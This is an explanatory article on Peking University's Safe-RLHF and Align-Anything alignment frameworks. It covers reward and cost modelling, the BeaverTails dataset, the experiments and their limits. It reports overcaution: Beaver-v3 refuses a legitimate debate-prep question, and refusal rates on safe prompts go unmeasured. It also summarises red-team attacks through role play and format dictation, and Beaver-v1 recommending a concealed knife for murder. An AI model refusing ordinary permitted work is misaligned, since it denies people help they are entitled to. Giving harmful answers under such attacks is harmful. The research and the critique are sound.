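# Safe-RLHF and Align-Anything: Peking University's open-source alignment frameworks

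## The team, its first release and the BeaverTails dataset (2023)

Safe-rlhf and Align-Anything are open-source codebases for training AI models on human feedback, published by PKU-Alignment, a research team at Peking University. Safe-rlhf came out in 2023 and works on text-only language models. It accompanies a training method called Safe RLHF, in which one model scores how helpful an answer is, a second scores how harmful it is, and training raises the first score while keeping the second under a limit. Align-Anything followed in 2024 and extends feedback training to models that also handle images, audio and video. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on whether such models follow instructions rather than whether they cause harm.

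### How training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the usual three-step version.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this.

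In the second step the model produces several answers to the same prompt and people say which they like better. Two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better, make a preference pair. From many such pairs, developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, R. The link between the numbers and the human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

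p(better beats worse) = σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers score the same, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)) over all the pairs.

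The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change no prediction, so a reward model can rank answers, but a score of zero has no special meaning. Ranking is enough to train a model to produce more of what people like, but not to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. This is one reason the Peking University team collected safe-or-unsafe labels as well as rankings.

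The third step is reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gave it. Training then maximizes the average of

R(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

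The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. (Averaged over answers, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) PPO also limits how far any single update can move the model, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The penalty matters because the reward model is only accurate on answers like those it learned from, and a model that drifts far from them can find bad answers that score well. The penalty also helps to stop the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

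All this is cumbersome. Developers have to train several models and keep generating fresh answers throughout the last step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO. They started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward R, the best possible model is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the model: R(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Z is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that involves no reward model at all:

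L = −log σ( β log[π(better)/π₀(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π₀(worse)] )

averaged over the preference pairs. Each update makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, and the push is stronger where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. That weighting turned out to be important: a naive version without it could make the model degenerate. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue. Dropping the reward model and the reinforcement learning also makes training simpler to implement and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

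Safe RLHF uses PPO. DPO in its original form learns from one ranking per pair of responses, whereas Safe RLHF needs two separate scores and changes the balance between them during training. The Align-Anything experiments use both PPO and DPO.

OpenAI's earlier work had shown why helpfulness and harmlessness might need separate scores. The two conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, and a single ranking forces the labeler to decide which matters more. OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, and left finding a better solution to future work.

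### The team and its earlier work

Yaodong Yang of Peking University's Institute for AI is the corresponding author of the main papers behind both codebases. Juntao Dai, Xuehai Pan, Ruiyang Sun and Jiaming Ji share first authorship of *Safe RLHF* (2024), the paper that describes the method. The National Natural Science Foundation of China and the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission funded the work. Ji is also one of the five core authors of Align-Anything, with Jiayi Zhou, Hantao Lou, Boyuan Chen and Donghai Hong. This later project has a wider group of co-authors, including people at Huawei, Alibaba and the AI company Baichuan.

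The group's background is in safe reinforcement learning, a field that mostly trains simulated robots and similar agents to earn rewards without doing damage. In May 2023 it published a library of such algorithms, which *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes as a replacement for a toolkit that OpenAI had released in 2019 and then stopped maintaining. The Safe RLHF paper's four first authors all worked on the library. A companion project, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), is a benchmark for testing these algorithms. Three of the four projects pinned on the team's GitHub page, PKU-Alignment, are still safe reinforcement learning tools, and the fourth is safe-rlhf.

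The team carried over the idea of a constraint from safe reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. In safe reinforcement learning, it also receives a cost, and it must maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost below a fixed threshold. The designer decides how much harm is tolerable, and the algorithm adjusts how heavily to weigh the cost. This spares the designer from guessing in advance a fixed rate at which to subtract the cost from the reward. OmniSafe already included PPO-Lag, a version of PPO that works this way and also dates from OpenAI's 2019 work.

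The algorithm already existed, but Dai and colleagues present their work as the first to combine it with RLHF. The hard part is obtaining the cost signal. A simulator can automatically detect when a robot breaks a rule, but no simple program can determine whether a paragraph of text is harmful, so the team needed many human judgments.

### What safe-rlhf released

The release includes code, data and trained models. The code covers SFT, preference model training, Safe RLHF and the two methods the team compared it against, ordinary PPO and "reward shaping" (the fixed-rate subtraction described above). The data include all the preference labels from three rounds of training, the team's evaluation prompts, and the outputs behind its main comparisons. This is more than many RLHF papers offer, and it lets outsiders check the results as well as rerun the training.

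The team built its Beaver models from its own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. According to the upload history of PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-v1.0-reward* (2023) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the team uploaded its first reward model in July 2023, three months before the first version of the Safe RLHF paper. The files for PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-v2.0* date from around April 2024. By the third version, the share of harmful answers on the team's own test prompts had fallen from 53% to about 2%.

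Publishing the scoring models alongside the finished chatbot lets other researchers score their own models' answers. In an example from the documentation for PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, a user says hello, the assistant offers to help, and the cost model returns −10.75. Negative scores mean safe, so this exchange is rated very safe. The license prohibits commercial use.

For a university group or a small company, the data may be the most valuable part. Dai and colleagues put the cost of the annotations at around $70,000 and the training equipment at about $120,000. Each round of training took 10 to 20 hours on an eight-GPU server, but collecting the labels for it took about three weeks, including one week of quality control.

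Releasing all this publicly is risky because someone can reverse the training objective and use the labels showing which answers are more harmful to train a harmful model. The team acknowledges this and asks people not to do it, but the request offers little protection.

### BeaverTails

The team described its data collection in a separate paper, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The BeaverTails dataset contains questions and answers with human labels for safety, helpfulness and harmlessness.

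BeaverTails comes in two sizes. The smaller has 30,207 question-answer pairs, each labeled by one person. The larger has 99,734 distinct pairs, built from 16,851 prompts, and on average more than three people labeled each one. Its size is usually quoted as 333,963, which is the number of labels. About 55% of those labels are "unsafe". The larger set also has 361,903 comparisons between answers for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness.

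Most of the questions are meant to draw out harmful answers. The team took them from two existing collections, including a set of "red-team" conversations in which people working with the AI company Anthropic tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behavior. The team kept only the opening question of each conversation. For the smaller set, Alpaca-7B then wrote several answers to each question, at a setting that makes its output unusually varied. Alpaca was a good source of both safe and unsafe answers to the same question because it had little safety training. But it was a weak model even in 2023, and a stronger model would not necessarily make the same mistakes.

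**The safety label.** Annotators first checked each pair against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drug abuse, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behavior
- sexually explicit and adult content
- controversial topics and politics
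- misinformation about ethics, laws and safety
- terrorism and organized crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A question-answer pair is labeled "safe" only if it poses no risk in any of the 14 harm categories. The label applies to the pair as a whole, so a dangerous question with an answer that neutralizes the risk counts as safe. Many content filters instead look for toxic language wherever it occurs. When Ji and colleagues tried Google's Perspective API on answers to 140 hostile prompts, it flagged exchanges about sexual content in which the model had answered appropriately, apparently because the questions contained explicit words.

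The safety label involved a lot of judgment, and another team could reasonably have decided several of the cases in the annotator instructions differently. A garbled answer claiming that January 6, 2021 was the date of a Ukrainian election counts as safe because the error has no bearing on safety, law or morality. An answer that says drunk driving is illegal but adds "please drive slowly" is unsafe. Strong opinions on politics are also unsafe, and even an accurate statistic about a disadvantaged group calls for caution.

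Annotators then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they had to ignore safety, law and morality and consider only whether the answer gave the questioner what they wanted. For harmlessness, they had to put the safest answer first and rank every safe answer above every unsafe one.

In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user asks for help becoming a serial killer. One answer declines to advise on illegal activities, while the other starts explaining the planning and patience required. The second ranks higher for helpfulness because it does what the user asked, and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. However, the BeaverTails instructions place a bare refusal below, for harmlessness, a safe answer that also offers guidance or explains the law.

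A model trained only on the helpfulness ranking would learn to assist with crimes, so the harmlessness ranking is needed too. Keeping the two separate means nobody has to decide, for each pair of responses, how much helpfulness a given amount of harm is worth. In a test judged by GPT-4, Ji and colleagues found that a model trained on the separate rankings beat Alpaca-7B on harmlessness 83% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on a single mixed ranking. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

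AIJet Data, a Chinese company, recruited the annotators. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required at least 90% agreement with the research team's answers. They worked full time for an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly 2 to 2.6 times Beijing's minimum wage of $3.55.

At first, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers on issues such as gun control and whether a false answer counts as harmful. The researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. The team then split the task into two stages and presented the 14 categories as a series of yes-or-no questions, which raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%, the level the team required before accepting a batch.

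Agreement among the annotators was lower. They gave the same safety label 82% of the time, but agreed on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. The safety labels therefore look considerably more dependable than the rankings. If each comparison is a choice between two answers, guessing would give 50% agreement. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time, although on different material. Dai and colleagues later reported 69% for helpfulness and 67% for harmlessness, compared with 62% when annotators gave a single overall preference. That suggests separate questions are easier to answer consistently, but the BeaverTails figures are no better than the 62% for a single preference.

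High agreement with the researchers also means that the labels reflect one team's view of what is harmful. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators came from similar cultural backgrounds and may represent a narrow range of preferences. They also note that some of the 14 categories overlap heavily and child abuse and animal abuse have few examples. Like the Beaver models, the dataset is free for non-commercial use only.

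## How Safe RLHF trains a model, and what its experiments found (2023–2024)

Safe RLHF takes its helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness rankings. Dai and colleagues designed a new kind of model, the cost model, to score harmfulness. It learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels together. The paper was a spotlight at ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

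### The cost model

Both scoring models start as copies of LLaMA-7B, the base model for Alpaca. The team replaces the final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

For each preference pair, the cost model C then learns by minimizing this loss:

L = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(less harmful))

Here s₁ is +1 if annotators labeled the more harmful answer unsafe and −1 if they labeled it safe, and s₂ is defined the same way for the less harmful answer. The first part is a ranking term, the Bradley–Terry loss from ordinary reward models, which shrinks as the more harmful answer's cost rises above the other's. The other two parts form a classification term, which pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

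If the cost model gives an answer a cost of +2, the classification term adds 0.13 to the loss when annotators labeled the answer unsafe and 2.13 when they labeled it safe. In the second case, training pushes the cost down.

The ranking term alone could not set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, because it depends only on the difference between their costs. If the unsafe answer in a pair has a cost of +2 and the safe one −3, the ranking term is about 0.01, and the terms for the unsafe and safe answers are about 0.13 and 0.05. If both costs were ten points higher, the ranking term would still be 0.01, but the safe answer would have a cost of +7 and add about 7.00 to the loss.

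Dai and colleagues justify the classification term by imagining an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labeling an answer unsafe then means ranking it as more harmful than the imagined one, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives that ranking a probability of σ(C), where C is the labeled answer's cost. A cost of +2 therefore means an 88% chance that the answer is more harmful than the imagined one.

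The shared zero also makes the average cost across prompts meaningful. Annotators only compare answers to the same question, so a model trained on rankings alone could score every answer about burglary five points higher than every answer about gossip without losing accuracy.

### The constraint and the moving weight

The goal that Dai and colleagues start from is strict:

maximize the average of R(y), subject to C(y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer y

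Reinforcement learning improves averages, and it cannot easily guarantee anything about every answer a model might give. The team therefore settled for a weaker condition, with a margin d:

J_R = average of R(y)

J_C = average of C(y) + d

maximize J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0

With d = 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. Under the cost model, an answer with a cost of −3 has a 95% chance of being less harmful than a borderline one. This margin partly compensates for the weaker condition, but many very safe answers can still offset a few harmful ones in the average.

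To solve the constrained problem, the team uses a standard technique from optimization, the Lagrangian method. It folds the constraint into a single expression with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

min over the model, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ · J_C

While the model breaks the constraint, J_C is positive, so raising λ makes the expression larger. The model can reduce it only by becoming safer or more helpful, and safety counts for more as λ rises. Once J_C is negative, λ falls and helpfulness matters more again. Training alternates between updating the model and updating λ.

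The model's update combines two PPO losses:

L = (L_R − λ · L_C) / (1 + λ)

L_R is the usual PPO loss computed from the reward, and it falls as high-reward answers become more likely. L_C is the same loss computed from the cost, so the minus sign makes high-cost answers less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with λ. Reward and cost have equal weight when λ is 1, and the cost has four-fifths of the weight when λ is 4.

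The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model lowers the reward and raises the cost. Because the weights on reward and cost add up to one, the penalty's overall strength stays at β = 0.1 whatever the value of λ (leaving aside PPO's limit on each update). But the starting model changes every round. The penalty for Beaver-v2 measures drift from Beaver-v1, not Alpaca, so three rounds can add up to a large change.

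A further term keeps training the model on Alpaca's original example answers. The team used these because it did not have access to LLaMA's pretraining text. The term's weight was 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

After each step, the team updates λ on a logarithmic scale, which keeps it above zero:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · J_C

The learning rate α controls how fast λ changes, and J_C is estimated from a moving average of recent costs. Suppose d = 3, α = 0.04 and λ = 1. If the mean cost is −2, the model is safe on average but falls short of the margin d, so J_C = 1 and λ rises to 1.04. If the mean cost is −5, J_C = −2 and λ drops to 0.92.

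The extra λ on the right-hand side makes the multiplier change slowly when it is small. At λ = 0.1, a mean cost of −2 would raise it by only 0.4%. So if harmful answers returned after a long run of safe ones, the weight on the cost would rise slowly.

### Three rounds, from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

The team ran the process three times. In each round, the latest model generated three to six answers to every prompt, and annotators labeled them. The team trained a reward model and a cost model on the labels, then used PPO to train the next Beaver model.

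| | Round 1 (Beaver-v1) | Round 2 (Beaver-v2) | Round 3 (Beaver-v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs with two safe answers | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
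| Pairs with two unsafe answers | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
| Margin d | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Learning rate α for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Pairs with two unsafe answers fell from 44% of the data to 6%. As the models improved, the original prompts produced fewer failures to learn from, so before the second and third rounds the researchers attacked the models with new prompts and added the successful ones to the data. The first round required only an average cost below zero, and the researchers tightened this constraint afterward.

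Some of the successful attacks used role play, and others dictated the format of the answer. Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, it refused, recommended a small concealed knife, and then refused again. The team regards such partial refusals as a stage models pass through as they become both more helpful and more harmless.

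Annotators judged 2.45% of Beaver-v3's answers to the team's test prompts harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B.

The team also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' answers side by side, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In the human ratings, Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. In GPT-4's ratings, the gains were 244.91 and 268.31. Dai and colleagues call the two sets of ratings almost consistent. Both show gains in helpfulness and harmlessness, but the helpfulness gain was about a third smaller in GPT-4's ratings than in the human ones.

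The third round mostly improved helpfulness. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the changing weight, which led training to keep harmlessness roughly level because the model was already safe enough.

### Testing the design choices

The team first tested the effect of separate labels by having annotators give each pair of first-round answers one overall preference instead. The annotators agreed with each other less often than when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, and their agreement with the researchers dropped from at least 90% to below 80%. Ordinary PPO on the single preference made the model clearly more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

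An outside benchmark also supports the separation. In *RewardBench* (2024), a scoring model picks the better of two answers, and guessing gets 50%. On safety questions, the Beaver-v1 cost model scored 81.8% and the reward model 29.4%. On ordinary chat, the reward model scored 81.8% and the cost model 61.7%. The reward model's training labels deliberately ignored safety, which helps explain why it preferred unsafe answers, and using it without the cost model would be a mistake. Its 28.7% on the benchmark's harder chat questions is more worrying than its safety score, because it was trained to judge helpfulness.

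The second test replaced the moving λ with a fixed weight. The team trained models on R − ν · C with seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest values improved one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

This is good evidence that adjusting λ during training saves developers from searching for the right weight, but weaker evidence that a changing weight is better in itself. If λ eventually settles at some value, training with that value from the start has, in theory, the same best solution, and seven widely spaced trials could easily miss that value.

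Finally, the team tested the cost model without its classification term. Trained only on the first round's harmlessness rankings, it predicted those rankings with 69.5% accuracy and the safety labels with only 55.4%. The costs of safe and unsafe answers overlapped, so no threshold could separate them. The full cost model reached 74.47% on rankings and 95.62% on safety labels, so adding the labels seems to have improved the ranking predictions as well. The team also tried using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost. This improved harmlessness far less than the full cost model did, perhaps because a classifier learns whether an answer is safe but little about how harmful it is.

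The cost models' accuracy on safety labels fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. In the third round, 88.5% of answers were safe, counting both answers in every pair. If the test set had the same mix, a model that labeled every answer safe would have been more accurate than the third cost model.

### How far the results reach

The drop in harmful answers is large enough that at least some of the improvement is very likely real. The exact figures are less certain because the team controlled nearly every part of the test. The test combined prompts the team wrote for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that it had kept out of training, and 10% of the prompts from each of its red-teaming phases. The team's own crowdworkers decided which answers were harmful, and its instructions to GPT-4 listed the same 14 categories.

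The researchers compared several versions of the model from each training run and chose one to test that had not yet learned to produce bad answers that score well. They based the choice on a small human evaluation and on "unified" reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. Using this process for every method keeps the comparisons fair, but it favored models that scored well on the team's own reward and cost models. Someone who ran the code to the end might get a worse model.

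Later papers have often reused the same scorers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses Beaver-v1 as its example of Safe RLHF and uses Beaver-v1's reward and cost models for training and evaluation. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) still scores answers with the team's unified models but replaces GPT-4 with the stronger GPT-5.1 as the judge in head-to-head comparisons.

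The models also date from 2023. All have 7 billion parameters and build on the first LLaMA, which was already a generation behind when the paper came out. Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts, which left plenty of room to improve. The experiments do not show how much Safe RLHF would add to a model that already has good safety training. The method was also tested only on single exchanges, not on conversations in which a user works up to a harmful request over several messages. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also add checks before and after the model answers.

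The paper's largest gap is that it does not report how often the Beaver models refuse harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would get a very low score from the cost model, but Dai and colleagues said they wanted one that is "helpful, safe, and willing to respond". The helpfulness score should discourage needless refusals, particularly on the 27% to 30% of training prompts that had nothing to do with safety.

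One of the paper's own examples suggests that the team should have checked this. Asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 offered some, such as less crowded classrooms. The team counted this answer as a successful attack, and Beaver-v3 refused to answer. A student preparing for a debate would probably prefer Beaver-v2's answer.

Researchers could already use *XSTest* (2023), which consists largely of 250 safe prompts, to test whether a model refuses too much. The original version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. The study also covered Mistral models and GPT-4, but not Beaver.

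The closest outside evidence is indirect. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, compared Beaver with Llama 2 and a model they had trained. Averaged over a set of safety tests, Beaver scored 71.80, Llama 2 scored 73.80 and their model scored 77.16. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, Beaver scored 1.00, Llama 2 scored 7.60 and their model scored 13.33. Beaver was therefore much less helpful than models of similar safety, but it also had the oldest base model. Its low score could come from needless refusals or from weak answers, and AlpacaEval does not separate the two.

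## Align-Anything: feedback training for images, audio and video (2024–2025)

The team released Align-Anything in July 2024. Its eventual target is an any-to-any model, which can take in and produce any modality, such as text or video.

### One preference pair, step by step

PPO and DPO work with any modality, as long as the model can assign a probability to each answer. Most of the engineering work is converting very different datasets and models to a common form. The Align-Anything documentation explains how the code does this, and a single DPO example shows most of the process.

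Align-Anything's *Template and Dataset Customization* lists five fields for a record in the team's own dataset of questions about images: an image, a question, two answers, and a number marking the better answer. For example, a record might contain an image of two cats, the question "What are these?", two answers, and the label 2.

A formatter first turns the record into two conversations. Both open with a user turn containing an image placeholder followed by the question. The "chosen" conversation ends with answer 2 and the "rejected" one with answer 1. The image is passed separately. Each dataset needs its own short formatter because field names differ, but the rest of the code can then treat all datasets the same way.

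A chat template then writes each conversation as one string, in the layout the model learned during earlier training. The code uses the model's custom template if it has one, otherwise the template in Hugging Face's Transformers library, and a plain default if neither exists. The default copies only text and drops the image placeholder, so it suits text models better than image models.

Next, a processor converts the text into a list of token numbers and the image into pixel values, both stored as tensors (arrays of numbers).

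Transformers loads each model family with a different class, so LLaVA, which answers questions about images, needs different loading code from the text-only Llama. Align-Anything provides a single loader, AnyModel, which looks up the model's type and picks the right class. The team could reuse LLaVA's original class unchanged, but had to write extra code to prepare inputs for MiniCPM-V, which has no standard processor.

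Finally, a trainer runs the training loop. Each combination of algorithm and modality has its own trainer, and the trainers differ mainly in how they calculate the loss. SFT uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss. DPO requires the log-probability of both answers, given the image and the question, under the model being trained and under a frozen copy of the starting model.

At first the two models are identical, so the DPO loss is log 2, or 0.69. The team's experiments used β = 0.1. With that value, if training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 5), or 0.47.

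The same loss can also train a model to generate images. Meta's Chameleon-7B represents an image as 1,024 tokens, so it can assign a probability to an image just as it does to a sentence. Meta had not released the version that generates images, so the team fine-tuned the public one on a collection of artworks to add that ability.

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it. They do not give such a convenient probability. VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO*, part of the documentation for a newer training framework, describes a substitute, which is to add noise to both images in a pair and compare how well the current model and the frozen copy denoise each one.

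### Supported modalities and the 2025 additions

In spring 2025, the README that Ji and colleagues published with the code listed nine combinations of input and output:

| Input → output | SFT | Reward model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text → text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text + image → text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text + image → text + image | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text + audio → text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
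| Text + video → text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text → image | Yes | Unfinished | Yes | Unfinished |
| Text → video | Yes | Unfinished | Yes | Unfinished |
| Text → audio | Yes | Unfinished | Yes | Unfinished |
| Text + video → robot action | Yes | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished |

Align-Anything had therefore only partly achieved the aim in its name. Its code was complete for models that output text, whatever their input, but much less complete for models that generate images, video or audio. Users could train an ordinary image generator on a fixed set of preference pairs but could not train a reward model to score new images. The paper reports PPO results for image generation, but these come from Chameleon, which probably falls under the text-and-image row.

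Newer software has filled some of this gap. In VeRL-Omni's *DPO Training* recipe for images, the model generates several pictures for each prompt, a reward function scores them, and the best and worst become a new preference pair.

The team added several features to Align-Anything in early 2025, including GRPO (group relative policy optimization) in February. GRPO, the algorithm used to train the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compares several answers to the same prompt, so it does not need the extra model that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. The team's version supported only text.

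PPO also became faster. Generating new answers takes up much of the training time, and in March the team moved this step to vLLM, a program built for fast generation. This cut a run from about 150 minutes to 22, though the README does not specify the model or hardware. The change applied only to text-to-text training.

The team also added support for Huawei's Ascend chips, an alternative to Nvidia's, and training for robot-action models, which turn instructions and video into movements. The README shows a few example tasks, such as finding a basketball or picking up a spray bottle, but has no figures to support its claim that fine-tuning makes these models much safer. By April 2025, students in Peking University's course on large language models and alignment were using Align-Anything for their homework. The framework also supports Safe RLHF-V, a version of Safe RLHF for models that take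 images.

In February the team released Align-DS-V, an experimental model made with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It adds vision to an 8-billion-parameter text model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. According to PKU-Alignment's model card for *Align-DS-V*, it performed about as well as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's widely used multimodal model, on four visual tests, scoring slightly higher on two and lower on the other two.

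The card lists Align-DS-V at 27.0 on MathVista and 63.8 on the harder MathVision. The two benchmark labels are probably swapped, because the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists a model of similar size at 67.9 on MathVista and 25.0 on MathVision.

The team also reported that adding vision seemed to improve reasoning about text. The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 21.4 to 40.5. But most of these questions have four options, so the original model did worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with how it was tested. The other two gains were 1.5 and 1.2 points.

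### The align-anything-200k dataset

Most earlier preference datasets covered text or images. Ji and colleagues built a broader one, align-anything-200k, by taking prompts from 24 existing datasets, rewriting them with AI models, and collecting answers from 27 models. It covers the first eight rows of the table above, which the team calls subtasks.

People and AI models labeled the answers together, with GPT-4o helping on text and images and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on audio and video. They scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several criteria and gave reasons. Three criteria apply to every modality: whether the answer does what the prompt asks, whether it obeys logic and the laws of nature, and how much detail it gives. Others are specific to one modality. For example, a generated video also gets scores for smooth transitions between frames, a coherent story and natural movement.

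Each answer also comes with language feedback, a written critique with suggested improvements. The team added this because annotators often disagreed about which of two answers was better, especially outside plain text. To measure the effect, the team had 10 annotators compare 100 pairs from each subtask. For questions about images, agreement rose from 62.5% without language feedback to 70.5% with it. For generated audio, agreement rose from 58.7% to 64.3%. For text-only answers, it barely changed, from 73.2% to 74.1%.

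Agreement of 64% is still low, and higher agreement does not prove that the labels are better, since people who work from the same critique may adopt the opinions in it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's role raises a similar concern, because it helped to grade answers to questions about video and audio, including some answers it had written itself. Ji and colleagues also found that AI and human preferences matched less well when images, audio or video were involved, which is where the team most needed help. They acknowledge that their 45 human annotators were not diverse enough to represent people's preferences in general.

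The public release that Ji and colleagues posted on Hugging Face in December 2024 looks smaller than its name suggests, with about 85,600 rows, although one row may hold several annotations. A separate Align-Anything dataset provides 105,333 text-only questions and answers, refined by GPT-4, for instruction training.

### Learning from language feedback

A preference label shows which of two answers is better, but not why. The better answer might be more accurate but badly written, so the model needs many examples to learn which difference mattered. Ji and colleagues' method, called learning from language feedback, uses the written critiques to create answer pairs with clearer differences. It borrows from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles.

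The first step is to train a critic. The team takes a copy of the starting model and uses SFT to teach it to write the feedback c that annotators gave for a prompt x and an answer y. This means minimizing the average of

L = −log P(c | x, y)

In the second step, the original model answers a new prompt, the critic comments on the answer, and the model tries again with the critic's suggestions added to the prompt:

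y = model(x), c = critic(x, y), y* = model(x, c)

The rewritten answer y* and y form a preference pair, with y* preferred. The team can use these pairs for DPO or to train a reward model for PPO.

The critic needed training to be useful. On new prompts, rewrites that followed the trained critic's advice beat the original answers 57% to 67% of the time, depending on the modality. With the untrained starting model as the critic, rewrites won only 33% to 48% of the time, so its advice seems to have made answers worse more often than better.

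Even with the trained critic, at least a third of the rewrites were no better than the original. If the team treated every rewrite as the better answer, many of its training pairs had the wrong label. DPO and reward models can learn from noisy labels, but filtering out those pairs might have helped.

Written critiques can also be useful in reward modeling. *MM-RLHF*, a 2025 project with 120,000 human-labeled comparisons, trains a reward model to write a critique before giving a score.

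### Did it work?

The team ran DPO and PPO separately on the human-and-AI preference pairs and on an equal number of pairs made with language feedback (LF), then compared the results. The table shows how much each method changed the score from its starting value.

| Benchmark | Model | Start | DPO | DPO + LF | PPO | PPO + LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (image questions) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | +2.64 | +8.73 |
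| LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | +5.17 | +10.13 |
| MIA-Bench (complex image instructions) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.15 | +3.15 | +4.17 | +9.79 | +11.44 |
| MIA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.34 | +0.38 | +5.09 | +6.23 | +9.92 |
| ImageReward (image generation) | Chameleon-7B | −0.80 | +0.15 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| HPS v2 (image generation) | Chameleon-7B | 25.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.52 |
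| InterleavedBench (mixed text and images) | Chameleon-7B | 1.63 | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.15 |
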